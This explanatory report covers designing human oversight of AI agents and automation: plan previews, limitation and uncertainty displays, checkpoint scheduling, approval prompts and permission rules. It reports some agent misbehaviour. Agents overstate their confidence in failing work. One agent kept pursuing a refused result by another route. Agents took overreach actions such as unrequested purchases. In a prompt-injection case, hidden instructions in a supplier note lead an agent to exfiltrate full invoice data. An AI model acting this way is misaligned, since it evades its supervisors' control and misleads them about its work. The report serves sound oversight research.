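Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, found 85 plan files that developers had stored in public software projects. The files ranged from 116 to 5,227 words and averaged 876, though 66 of them came from one project, so the average may not be typical. At 240 words a minute, the average plan takes nearly four minutes to read and the longest about 22. One practitioner interviewed by Felder and colleagues would read at most a page before accepting a plan, and later found that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes.

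Plans get long partly because they serve both the agent, which needs every file name and command, and the supervisor, who needs only what could lead to an objection. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) recommends emphasising milestones and collapsing routine actions. The supervisor's version is best limited to steps that are expensive or hard to undo, including anything outsiders will see.

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent has a twenty-step plan for the 64 March invoices, which total €48,000. The account holds €51,000.

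| Steps | What the agent does | Costly or hard to undo? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Reads the invoices, compares them with orders and the supplier register, looks for duplicates, checks the balance | No |
| 9 | Emails two suppliers about amounts that look wrong | Yes |
| 10–12 | Drafts the payment list, sorts it, checks it against the spending limit | No |
| 13 | Replaces one supplier's account number | Yes |
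| 14 | Sends the payments | Yes |
| 15–19 | Collects the bank's confirmations, compares them with the list, marks and files the invoices, drafts a report | No |
| 20 | Closes March in the accounts | Yes |

Sixteen steps can stay folded away. The other four become the preview:

| Decision | Main assumption | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Email two suppliers about invoices totalling €1,200 | The orders are correct | Two needless complaints |
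| Use the new account number on one supplier's invoice | The invoice is genuine | The money may be lost |
| Pay the other 62 invoices on Thursday: €46,800, leaving €4,200 | €4,200 covers Friday's wages | Staff are paid late |
| Close March | No more March invoices will arrive | An accountant must reopen the month |

The bookkeeper can read this in under a minute, and will probably want to phone the supplier about the new account number.

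The agent cannot write this preview at the start, because it learns about the wrong amounts and the new account number only by reading the invoices. It should do the first eight steps, which change nothing, and then show the preview. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, likewise found that a preview matters most between preparation and execution. Nearly all the students disliked one task because the agent sent an email without showing it to them first.

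The folded steps should still leave a short trace, such as "64 invoices read, no duplicates", with the details one click away, because a mistake in a harmless-looking step can affect a later decision. For instance, the agent might treat two real invoices as duplicates and leave one unpaid. If the plan changes after the bookkeeper has read it, they need to read only the affected line, such as "61 payments instead of 62, because one supplier has withdrawn its invoice".

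## Showing what the system cannot do or has not considered

A preview shows what a system will do, but not whether the system can do it well. Whitlow and colleagues therefore wanted supervisors to have feedback on the automation's limitations as well as its status, behaviour and intentions. There are three kinds of limitation, and each calls for different feedback.

| Kind of limit | Example for a delivery robot | What the operator needs |
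|---|---|---|
| Boundary: conditions the system was not built for | The robot cannot climb a kerb higher than 10 cm | To know the boundary beforehand, and to get a warning when the robot comes near it |
| Uncertainty: doubt about the present case | The shape ahead may be a bag or a dog | To see how much doubt there is while there is still time to act |
| Missing fact: something relevant that the system has no data on | A school on the route lets out at three | To know which fact is missing, so as to supply it |

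A general "low confidence" warning can't cover all three. A system may assign high confidence to a route because it has no data on what makes the route bad.

### Boundaries that the system may not recognise

Some of a system's limits are easy to announce. A car that steers by lane markings will have trouble at roadworks where the markings end. If its map shows the roadworks 800 metres ahead, the car can give a driver travelling at 70 miles an hour about 26 seconds' notice. The driver may get hardly any notice if the car relies on its camera.

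Warning supervisors is harder when the system does not detect that it has exceeded its limits. Jalaeian and colleagues argue that automation cannot reliably determine when its picture of the world is wrong. Mud on a vehicle's sensors, for instance, can make a clear road look full of obstacles. An irrigation system with no current weather data may water a field in the rain. Neither system detects a problem that it could report.

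They recommend showing the system's interpretation next to information that could contradict it. For the robot, the display could outline the detected obstacles on the camera picture. An outline around empty space would show the operator that something is wrong with the sensors, even though the robot has reported no fault.

### Factors that the system has no data on

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) is about software that helps plan an aircraft's route. Such tools often have an incomplete model of the world, which makes them "brittle", meaning that they can fail in situations their designers did not anticipate. According to *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997), the usual safeguard is to keep a person in the loop who can apply their own expertise. But that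 person can't easily make up for a gap in the software's model if they don't know about it.

Designers often know that a factor matters but leave it out of the software's model because they cannot collect data on it. Whitlow and colleagues proposed including such factors in the model as empty entries. Whenever the software presents a decision, it can then list the relevant entries that are still empty, so the supervisor can judge the decision more critically and correct it with what they know.

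Suppose a robot has to choose between two streets at three in the afternoon. The software knows the distances, the reported closures and the robot's usual speed. It has empty entries for crowds and ice. The display could read:

> Take Mill Street: 9 minutes (Bridge Street: 12). Not considered: crowds, ice.

The operator knows that a school on Mill Street lets out at three, and that a crowd of children usually delays a robot by six minutes. Mill Street would then take 15 minutes instead of 9, so Bridge Street is better. Bridge Street is still better if the operator puts the chance of a crowd at only 70%, because the expected time on Mill Street is then 9 + 0.7 × 6 = 13.2 minutes.

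The display would be more useful with one more line: "Bridge Street is faster if anything delays the robot on Mill Street by more than 3 minutes." The software can work this out without any data on crowds, and the operator no longer needs a precise estimate of the delay.

Jalaeian and colleagues would go further and show which data the person has, which the system has, which both have and which neither has. For this delivery, the result might be:

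| | The system has data | The system has no data |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator knows** | Reported road closures | The school lets out at three |
| **The operator does not know** | The robot's speed on each street last week | Whether the customer's gate is open |

The operator can correct the route for the school. Nobody knows about the gate, so the operator has to ring the customer or accept the risk of a wasted trip.

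Whitlow and colleagues did not test their proposal, and the closest test is not very encouraging. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) reports an online experiment in which people made predictions with a model's help. Prompting them to consider relevant factors the model lacked changed how they combined its output with those factors, but did not necessarily improve their predictions. The effect also varied with their expertise in the subject. One possible reason for the lack of clear improvement is that people can know a factor is missing without knowing how far to adjust for it. The three-minute margin in the example is meant to supply the size of that adjustment, but it is also untested.

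The list also takes time to read, 20 minutes a day for an operator who gets 200 recommendations and spends six seconds on each list. If the list is always the same, the operator will soon stop reading it, as the SEEV model's expectancy term would predict, and will then miss the one occasion when it matters. As with an agent's assumptions, the display should name only the factors that could plausibly reverse the decision, such as crowds near a school in the afternoon or ice on a freezing morning. The software has to choose these factors using indirect data, such as the time or the temperature, so it will sometimes leave out one that matters.

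A list of what the system cannot do or has not considered cannot include anything the designers never thought of. A short, tidy list may make a recommendation look more thorough than it is.

### Experiments with uncertainty displays

A system's uncertainty changes from moment to moment, so its average reliability is a poor guide to whether to follow it now. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied this with a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle icing in flight. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continual updates of its confidence.

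The pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, which matters because ice on the wings and ice on the tail can call for nearly opposite recoveries. Both groups had some information about the aid's reliability, so the experiment doesn't show how pilots with none would have done.

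Studies of automated driving have found similar results. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, had people do other tasks in a simulator while the car drove itself. Some saw a symbol of an uncertain face when the situation was unclear. When the automation failed, these drivers had more time left before a collision than the others. They also knew more about the automation's fallibility, but trusted it more.

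*Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, describes another experiment, by Helldin and colleagues (2013), in which seven bars on the dashboard showed the car's uncertainty. Drivers who had the bars spent longer looking away from the road and doing other things, but still took over faster when they had to. Helldin's doctoral thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, concludes more cautiously that showing a system's reasoning and performance can improve people's performance and help them judge how far to trust the system, but may also increase their workload and slow their decisions.

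Kunze and colleagues measured these drawbacks along with the benefits. Their 34 participants searched for shapes on a tablet while a simulated car drove them along a motorway for 20 minutes, through fog of varying thickness. For half of the drivers, the dashboard showed an animated heart that beat 50 times a minute in clear air and up to 140 times in thick fog. At the end, in the thickest fog, the car was seven seconds from hitting a stopped vehicle when it signalled the driver to take over.

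At the closest point, drivers with the display were 2.8 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others, and they swerved less sharply. They did not react significantly faster to the request, so the gain seems to come from what they did before it. When the fog thickened, they shifted about a fifth of their looking time from the tablet to the road, while the others hardly changed where they looked.

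However, these drivers spent 12% of their looking time on the display. They completed fewer searches, even when the air was clear, and reported significantly more effort. They particularly disliked having to keep checking the heart for changes. Kunze and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who monitored an uncertainty display for long periods began to miss its changes, and they suggest displays that people can follow in their peripheral vision.

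The displayed heart rate also tracked the fog perfectly, because the experimenters controlled both, and the only failure came when the heart was beating fastest. A real system has to estimate its own uncertainty. If the estimate is poor, a driver who relaxes when the heart slows could be worse off than one with no display.

### What makes stated confidence useful

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the results it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A supervisor who has to decide which results to check also needs the system to discriminate, which means giving higher confidence to its correct results than to its wrong ones.

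Suppose three AI agents each process the same 100 doubtful invoices. Each gets 70 right and 30 wrong, and the bookkeeper has time to check 40.

| Agent | Stated confidence | Results | Well calibrated? | Errors among the 40 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% for all | 70 of 100 correct | Yes | About 12, since the bookkeeper has to pick at random |
| B | 99% for 60 invoices, 90% for 40 | 54 of 60 and 16 of 40 correct | No | 24 |
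| C | 90% for 60 invoices, 40% for 40 | 54 of 60 and 16 of 40 correct | Yes | 24 |

Agent A's figure is accurate but doesn't help the bookkeeper find errors. Agent B is badly overconfident, yet the bookkeeper can find most of the errors by checking the invoices it rated lowest. But a bookkeeper who trusts the "90%" may not check them.

Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct result has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Agent A scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Agents B and C both score 0.79.

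### How well AI agents judge their own work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, then estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run the tests.

| Model | Average predicted success, finished work | Actual success | AUROC, finished work | AUROC, before work began |
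|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were very overconfident, and their estimates barely separated good work from bad. Each model's estimates were slightly better when made before any work existed, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewing agent. Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% in the first quarter of a task to 17% in the third, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed.

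In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found better discrimination in long research tasks, but only at the end. They had five open-weight models search the web for answers to hard questions and state their confidence at every step. Confidence in the final answer had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the uncertainty measures they tried scored above 0.60. Average confidence at that point was 77%, although only 31% of the runs succeeded.

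This is probably because agents often change direction. On one set of questions, agents changed direction at least once in 87% of runs, and the average was 8.5 changes per run. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then rose to 85% when it found the right man. The earlier figures applied to lines of search that it later dropped.

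Agents' confidence halfway through a task was more informative in command-line tasks, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. Li and colleagues suggest that early steps matter more in these tasks because they change files, which constrains later steps. A live confidence meter may therefore be somewhat useful for a coding agent, but for a research agent it would mostly distract the supervisor.

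The studies' contrasting results at the end of a task are harder to explain because the models and tasks differed. One possible explanation is that the agents in the command-line tasks could see what their commands did, whereas the reviewers in the study by Kaddour and colleagues could only read. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) offers some support for this, finding that tools for verifying a result keep an agent's confidence in line with its accuracy, while tools for gathering evidence, such as web search, lead to severe overconfidence.

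There are several ways to improve the figures:

- Ask for faults first. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate, overconfidence fell by up to 15 percentage points, at roughly twice the cost. For GPT, confidence fell equally for good and bad work, so discrimination did not improve. For Claude and Gemini it fell more for bad work, though not significantly so.
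- Rescale the figures against past results. This cut GPT's average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling leaves the ranking of results unchanged, so a model that discriminates poorly ends up like agent A.
- Train the agent on outcomes. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded agents for confidence that matched the eventual result, using a rule under which an honest estimate scores best on average. The squared error is one such rule. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time, always stating 77% gives an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.23² + 0.7 × 0.77² = 0.43, while stating 30% gives 0.21. The training turned a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early signal.
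- Estimate confidence from outside. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes a separate program that judges an agent's chance of success from the record of its whole run. It improved both calibration and discrimination, and worked on new kinds of task without retraining.

It is safest to assume that an agent's stated confidence is too high until a designer has compared it with the agent's results on the supervisor's kind of work.

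### A number, a category or a plain statement

A number is worth showing if the supervisor will use it to calculate or rank. If checking a payment takes three minutes and an undetected error wastes 30, a check is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds 10%. The bookkeeper can then let a result with 95% confidence pass and check one with 85%, provided the figures are well calibrated. If a higher figure only means that a result is more likely to be correct, the display should rank the results and leave out the percentages. It could also replace the agent's confidence figure with the agent's track record, such as "31 of the last 50 results like this were correct".

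A category is better when the supervisor has little time and only a few possible responses. A driver can't act differently at 63% than at 68%, but can respond to "watch the road" or "take the wheel". Each category should correspond to one response. Kunze and colleagues found that drivers adjusted to several levels of uncertainty, so more than two categories can sometimes work. Jalaeian and colleagues advise using numbers, icons and categories in simple, fairly certain conditions, and graphs that are always visible in complex, uncertain ones. A constant display best suits people who are already watching closely, because others have to keep glancing at it.

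The system should display its limits and the facts it has not considered in plain words, such as "cannot read handwritten invoices" or "not considered: crowds". Expressing them as a probability would only hide what the supervisor has to do.

When a system can identify the source of its uncertainty, stating it can also be better than giving a number. In one task that Kaddour and colleagues describe, an agent had added a new field to a book catalogue. The ordinary reviewer gave the work, which in fact failed, an 85% chance of success. The reviewer instructed to look for bugs gave it 25% and explained that the code assembling the catalogue's response would still leave the field out. A programmer could check that explanation by reading a few lines of code.

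## Placing approval points in a long task

An AI agent's stated confidence is too unreliable to show which steps need checking, so the designer has to decide where the agent should stop and wait for a person. Checking every step uses up the attention the agent was meant to save. A single check at the end takes little attention, but an early error can spoil all the work that follows. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time finishes only 36% of its tasks without an error (0.95²⁰ = 0.36).

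Designers use two kinds of stop. At a checkpoint, the supervisor checks the work so far, which limits how much the agent may have to redo. At an approval prompt, the supervisor allows or refuses one action before the agent carries it out, which can prevent irreversible harm.

### What a check costs and what it saves

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people use AI agents for tasks such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. People usually dealt with errors in four stages. They checked whether the result was what they wanted. If it wasn't, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first wrong one. They then told the agent how to correct it, and the agent redid the work from that step onwards. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one said that checking every step would be worse than doing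 the task alone.

The most common error was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and the one it took. In one case, the list showed a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July. A supervisor who checked only the agent's list would have missed the error.

Zhou and colleagues turned the four stages into a formula for the expected time to finish a task:

T[i, j] = c + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ F(i, m) × [D(i, m) + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)]

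The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j, because the first error could be at any of them.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T[i, j] | Expected time to finish if the supervisor has verified the work up to step i and next checks it after step j |
| c | Time to confirm whether the work is right |
| P(i, j) | Chance that every step from i + 1 to j is right, which is the product of their success rates |
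| V(j) | Expected time to finish from step j with the best choice of later checks (0 once the supervisor has verified the last step) |
| F(i, m) | Chance that step m is the first wrong one |
| D(i, m) | Time to diagnose the error by inspecting steps i + 1 to m |
| R(m, j) | Time for the agent to redo steps m to j |
| V(m − 1) | Expected time to finish from the last correct step, since the redone steps may also contain errors |

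The full version also includes the time to correct the agent. Zhou and colleagues leave this time out when they choose checkpoints, because someone has to correct every error no matter when it is found.

In their example, a task has five steps with success rates of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, diagnosing one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time. If the supervisor has verified the first three steps, should the next check come after step 4 or step 5?

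The calculation starts from the end. After step 4, only one check remains. It takes one unit, and with a chance of 0.15 the supervisor also has to diagnose step 5, wait for the agent to redo it and check again:

V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)), so V(4) = 1.3 / 0.85 = 1.53

If the supervisor goes straight to a check after step 5, the work can turn out in three ways:

- Both steps are right (chance 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72), and the task is finished.
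- Step 4 is wrong (0.15). The supervisor diagnoses one step, the agent redoes two, and they are back at step 3.
- Step 4 is right but step 5 is wrong (0.85 × 0.15 = 0.13). The supervisor diagnoses two steps, the agent redoes one, and they are back at step 4.

The expected time is therefore

T[3, 5] = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 2 + V(3)) + 0.1275 × (2 + 1 + 1.53)

Since this turns out to be the better choice, V(3) is equal to T[3, 5], and the equation gives 2.39. Checking after step 4 instead takes

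T[3, 4] = 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + 2.39) = 2.96

The extra check adds more work than it saves. Step 4 is right 85% of the time, and the supervisor then still has to check step 5, so the extra check adds 0.85 units on average. It saves the agent from redoing step 5 when step 4 was wrong (0.15 units) and the supervisor from inspecting step 4 when only step 5 was wrong (0.13 units), a total of 0.28 units.

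Whether the extra check is worthwhile depends on how long each part takes. If the agent needed five units to redo a step, the saving would rise to 0.88 and the check would be barely worthwhile. With all times equal to one unit, it would be worthwhile only if each of the two steps succeeded less than 62% of the time.

### A test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people from a university supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with checkpoints from the model and once with a single check at the end. The agent made an error in each of these six trials but not in a seventh.

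With the model's checkpoints, the average task took 13.54% less time, 229 seconds instead of 265. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the checkpoints, seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference. Most also disagreed that the checkpoints disrupted their work.

The saving came almost entirely from catching early errors. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the error was near the beginning and by only 2% when it was in the middle, and they added 4.5% when it was near the end. The agent failed in every trial of the comparison, and checkpoints save no time on a task without errors, so the average saving is larger than a supervisor could expect with an agent that often succeeds.

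The agent's work took up 78% of the time in these trials, while the supervisor spent 13% confirming and 9% diagnosing. In the model, a second of waiting has the same weight as a second of checking, which suits a supervisor who has to sit and watch. A supervisor with other work can use the wait, so the time the agent spends redoing work should count for less, and the best checkpoints are further apart.

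The exact position of checkpoints seems to matter less than their number. In simulations of the same three kinds of task, Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with checkpoints placed at random steps. The best random schedules had as many checkpoints as theirs and were only slightly slower. A designer who chooses a sensible number can therefore get most of the benefit without solving the formula, at least when the steps are about equally reliable.

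### Fewer checks as agents improve

The experiment's success rates, 87.5% to 93% per step, came from trials with 2025 agents. At those rates, the agent would complete only about a third of the tasks without an error. More reliable agents need far fewer checkpoints. In the five-step example, if each step succeeds 95% of the time, a single check at the end gives the lowest expected time, 2.8 units, compared with 5.8 for checking after every step.

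Zhou and colleagues found the same trend for a 16-step image-editing task. At success rates of 70% or less, the best schedule has a check after nearly every step. The number of checks drops quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remains. When the researchers made four middle steps less reliable than the rest, the checks clustered around those steps. An agent that is reliable overall may therefore still need a checkpoint at the part of a task it does badly.

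A schedule that saves the most time can be dangerous if the agent does something irreversible. Even if the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, 15% of 16-step tasks would contain an error (1 − 0.99¹⁶), and the supervisor would discover it only at the end. An edited image can still be fixed then, but a payment to the wrong supplier will already have gone out. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model counts only time, and suggest mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

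### How people respond to approval prompts

The model also assumes that the supervisor recognises bad work when checking it. Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggest that people often miss bad work when the check is an approval prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts but refused 39% of the plans the agent presented.

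Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. The figures for prompts and plans also measure different things, since a user may refuse a harmless plan because they want something else. Still, the contrast suggests that people are more willing to engage with a proposal for the whole task than with one command out of hundreds. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

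To find out whether people would catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At one point in each session, the text of a normal prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated check, a program that reviews actions and blocks risky ones.

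| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89%. Adding the testers' refusals to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937.

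People also seemed to get used to the prompts. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The decline is still consistent with the long record of people ignoring repeated warnings.

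Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make the automated check the default. The testers' own work was not at risk, and people may read more carefully when a command could delete something of theirs. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more alert than usual. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many safe ones the automated check would have blocked.

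Willison (2026), a software developer, comments on the experiment in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe, but points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Experienced users seem to move away from approving each action. The Decoder reported, from Anthropic's usage data, that new users let the agent run without any approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had apparently replaced approval with looser monitoring.

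### What a prompt has to show

Besides being repetitive, prompts can leave out an action's effect, and then even an attentive person can't judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt told them too little. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

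An action that is harmless by itself can also become harmful because of earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

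Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 approval requests each, half of them unsafe. The volunteers were split into four groups of 20, and each group saw a different type of prompt. The first briefly described the action, and the second gave its exact details. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked them in a statement of the consequence, such as that the attachment came from the full invoice data.

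| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence linked to evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the missing facts. Stating the consequence seems to have helped further, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The adjusted improvement over the log was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt. These volunteers were also unusually likely to be suspicious, since half the requests they saw were unsafe. In normal use, where perhaps one request in a thousand is unsafe, they might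 have missed more.

The better prompts took 33 seconds each, about twice as long as plain ones, so a hundred decisions would take 55 minutes instead of 27. Few supervisors could give that much attention to every action, but they could give it to the five or ten that matter most.

### Rules written in advance

One way to reduce prompts is to let people decide once for a whole class of actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond those tasks, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

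One group approved every action. In the second group, a language model let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten, including all the overreach, to the person. People in the third group set their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Language model reviews first | Own rules |
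|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules reduced the number of prompts but also weakened protection. The difference in overreach blocked between the first and third groups was statistically reliable, but the saving in time was not. People set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", so those decisions came back to them as prompts, and they usually approved the actions. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 by hand.

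It is unclear why people with rules approved more. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger. They also saw prompts only for actions they had set to "ask", so their approval rate leaves out people who had banned an action outright. That can't explain the whole difference. For the lounge pass, 19 of the 31 people who saw the prompt approved it. Even if the other four people in the group had all refused, the rate would be 54%, compared with 32% in the group asked to approve every action.

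Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which most travellers might welcome. But people also approved 24 of the 56 overreach actions they had said beforehand the assistant should never take. People in all three groups felt about equally in control, so a supervisor's sense of control is a poor measure of protection.

Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to improve oversight. The second group received ten prompts instead of 18 but blocked no more overreach than people who had to approve every action. The session was short, so fatigue may have had little time to develop, and fewer prompts could help more over a working day. But Yan's prompts did not show how each action related to the assigned task, and people may need that information as much as fewer interruptions.

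### What practitioners do with permission requests

*Let the Agent Do It?* combines interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Fewer people may read carefully than these figures suggest, because people judge their own habits poorly and Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

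One interviewee thought that prompts defeated the purpose of a fast agent because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Under time pressure, some interviewees approved requests without much thought. The study therefore advises designers not to treat repeated approval of an action as a sign that the user wants the agent to repeat it in future.

Most practitioners (77%) looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain wider access to the system, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Almost all were more willing to let an agent read than make changes. 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full control of the system. These refusals are good candidates for a "never" rule, because a prompt would use up attention on a question the person has already settled.

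Refusing a request may not stop the agent from pursuing the same result. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on in another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the limits. An approval prompt should therefore let the supervisor either refuse the one action or rule out the result by any route, for example with "do not do anything that needs my password".

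### Which actions deserve a human decision

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found approval prompts in 15 of 21 systems and rated them the most demanding way for people to control an agent. It proposes letting low-risk actions run without approval and asking only about high-risk ones.

The rule for confirmations can help decide where to place approval points. A check is worthwhile if the loss it prevents, on average, outweighs the time it takes. Suppose 1% of an agent's changes to suppliers' account numbers are wrong, and the bookkeeper needs two minutes to check each change and catches half of the errors. If a wrong payment took 20 minutes to reverse, each check would save an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × 20 minutes, or six seconds, and would not be worth doing. If a wrong payment meant losing €5,000 for good, each check would save an average of €25,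 which is more than two minutes of the bookkeeper's time is worth.

Each unnecessary prompt can make the supervisor less likely to catch an error at a necessary one. If dozens of trivial prompts lowered the chance of catching it from 50% to 10%, the same check would save only €5.

A person's decision adds most when a mistake would be hard to undo and the supervisor knows something that the agent does not, such as what the instruction was really for. If an automated check can recognise the danger as well as a person can, it should do so first, because it does not get tired. For the bookkeeper's agent, the division could look like this:

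| Action | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, match them with orders, draft payments | The agent | It changes nothing outside the draft |
| Sort invoices into folders | The agent, with a list of changes and a way to undo them | Mistakes are cheap to reverse |
| Pay from the wages account | Nobody: a fixed rule forbids it | The answer is the same every time |
| Pay a supplier's new account number | The bookkeeper, after an automated check | The money may be lost, and the bookkeeper can phone the supplier |
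| Process 200 invoices in an unfamiliar format | The agent, with a checkpoint after the first ten | An early misreading would affect all the rest |

The bookkeeper could narrow the rules with experience. Yan suggests that when someone keeps approving messages to the same recipient, the system could propose a rule that allows those messages but still ask about new recipients. Since people also approve things out of habit, the system should show which cases the rule would cover and wait for the bookkeeper to accept it. For reversible actions, Yan also suggests a short countdown during which the person can cancel, so the bookkeeper has to act only when something looks wrong. This suits sorting invoices but would be a poor safeguard for a payment, because a bookkeeper who is away from the screen would approve it by doing nothing.

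## Testing whether supervisors are aware

An approval point works only if the supervisor knows enough at that moment to refuse a bad action. Yan's experiment showed that supervisors' sense of control does not reliably indicate whether they know enough, so a test has to create moments when an aware supervisor would answer or act differently from an unaware one.

### A test procedure

For the bookkeeper's invoice agent, a test could go like this:

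1. Choose the moments that matter, such as just before the payments go out, and write down what the bookkeeper should know and do at each. Do this before the first run, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever people did as reasonable.
2. Prepare a normal and a faulty version of each scenario, identical up to the fault. The faulty versions contain seeded faults, errors that the tester places on purpose. One might trigger an alert, another might show only in the ordinary status, and a third might be missing from the agent's report. Use a copy of the accounts, so that a missed fault harms nobody.
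3. Give the bookkeeper other work to do at the same time, such as answering emails, and explain how important it is compared with supervising the agent.
4. At the chosen moments, record what the bookkeeper knows and whether they act correctly and in time. Over the whole run, record how many emails they answer and how often they stop the agent for no reason.

The normal runs show how much attention the display takes when nothing is wrong, which is most of the time. Testers also need them to count false alarms.

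The questions should cover what is happening now, what it means and what will happen next. For *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) wrote 91 yes-or-no questions for a simulated flying task, in which people switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. The table shows some of their questions beside invented ones for the invoice agent.

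| | Fuel task | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Present state | Is this pump on? | Has the agent sent any payments yet? |
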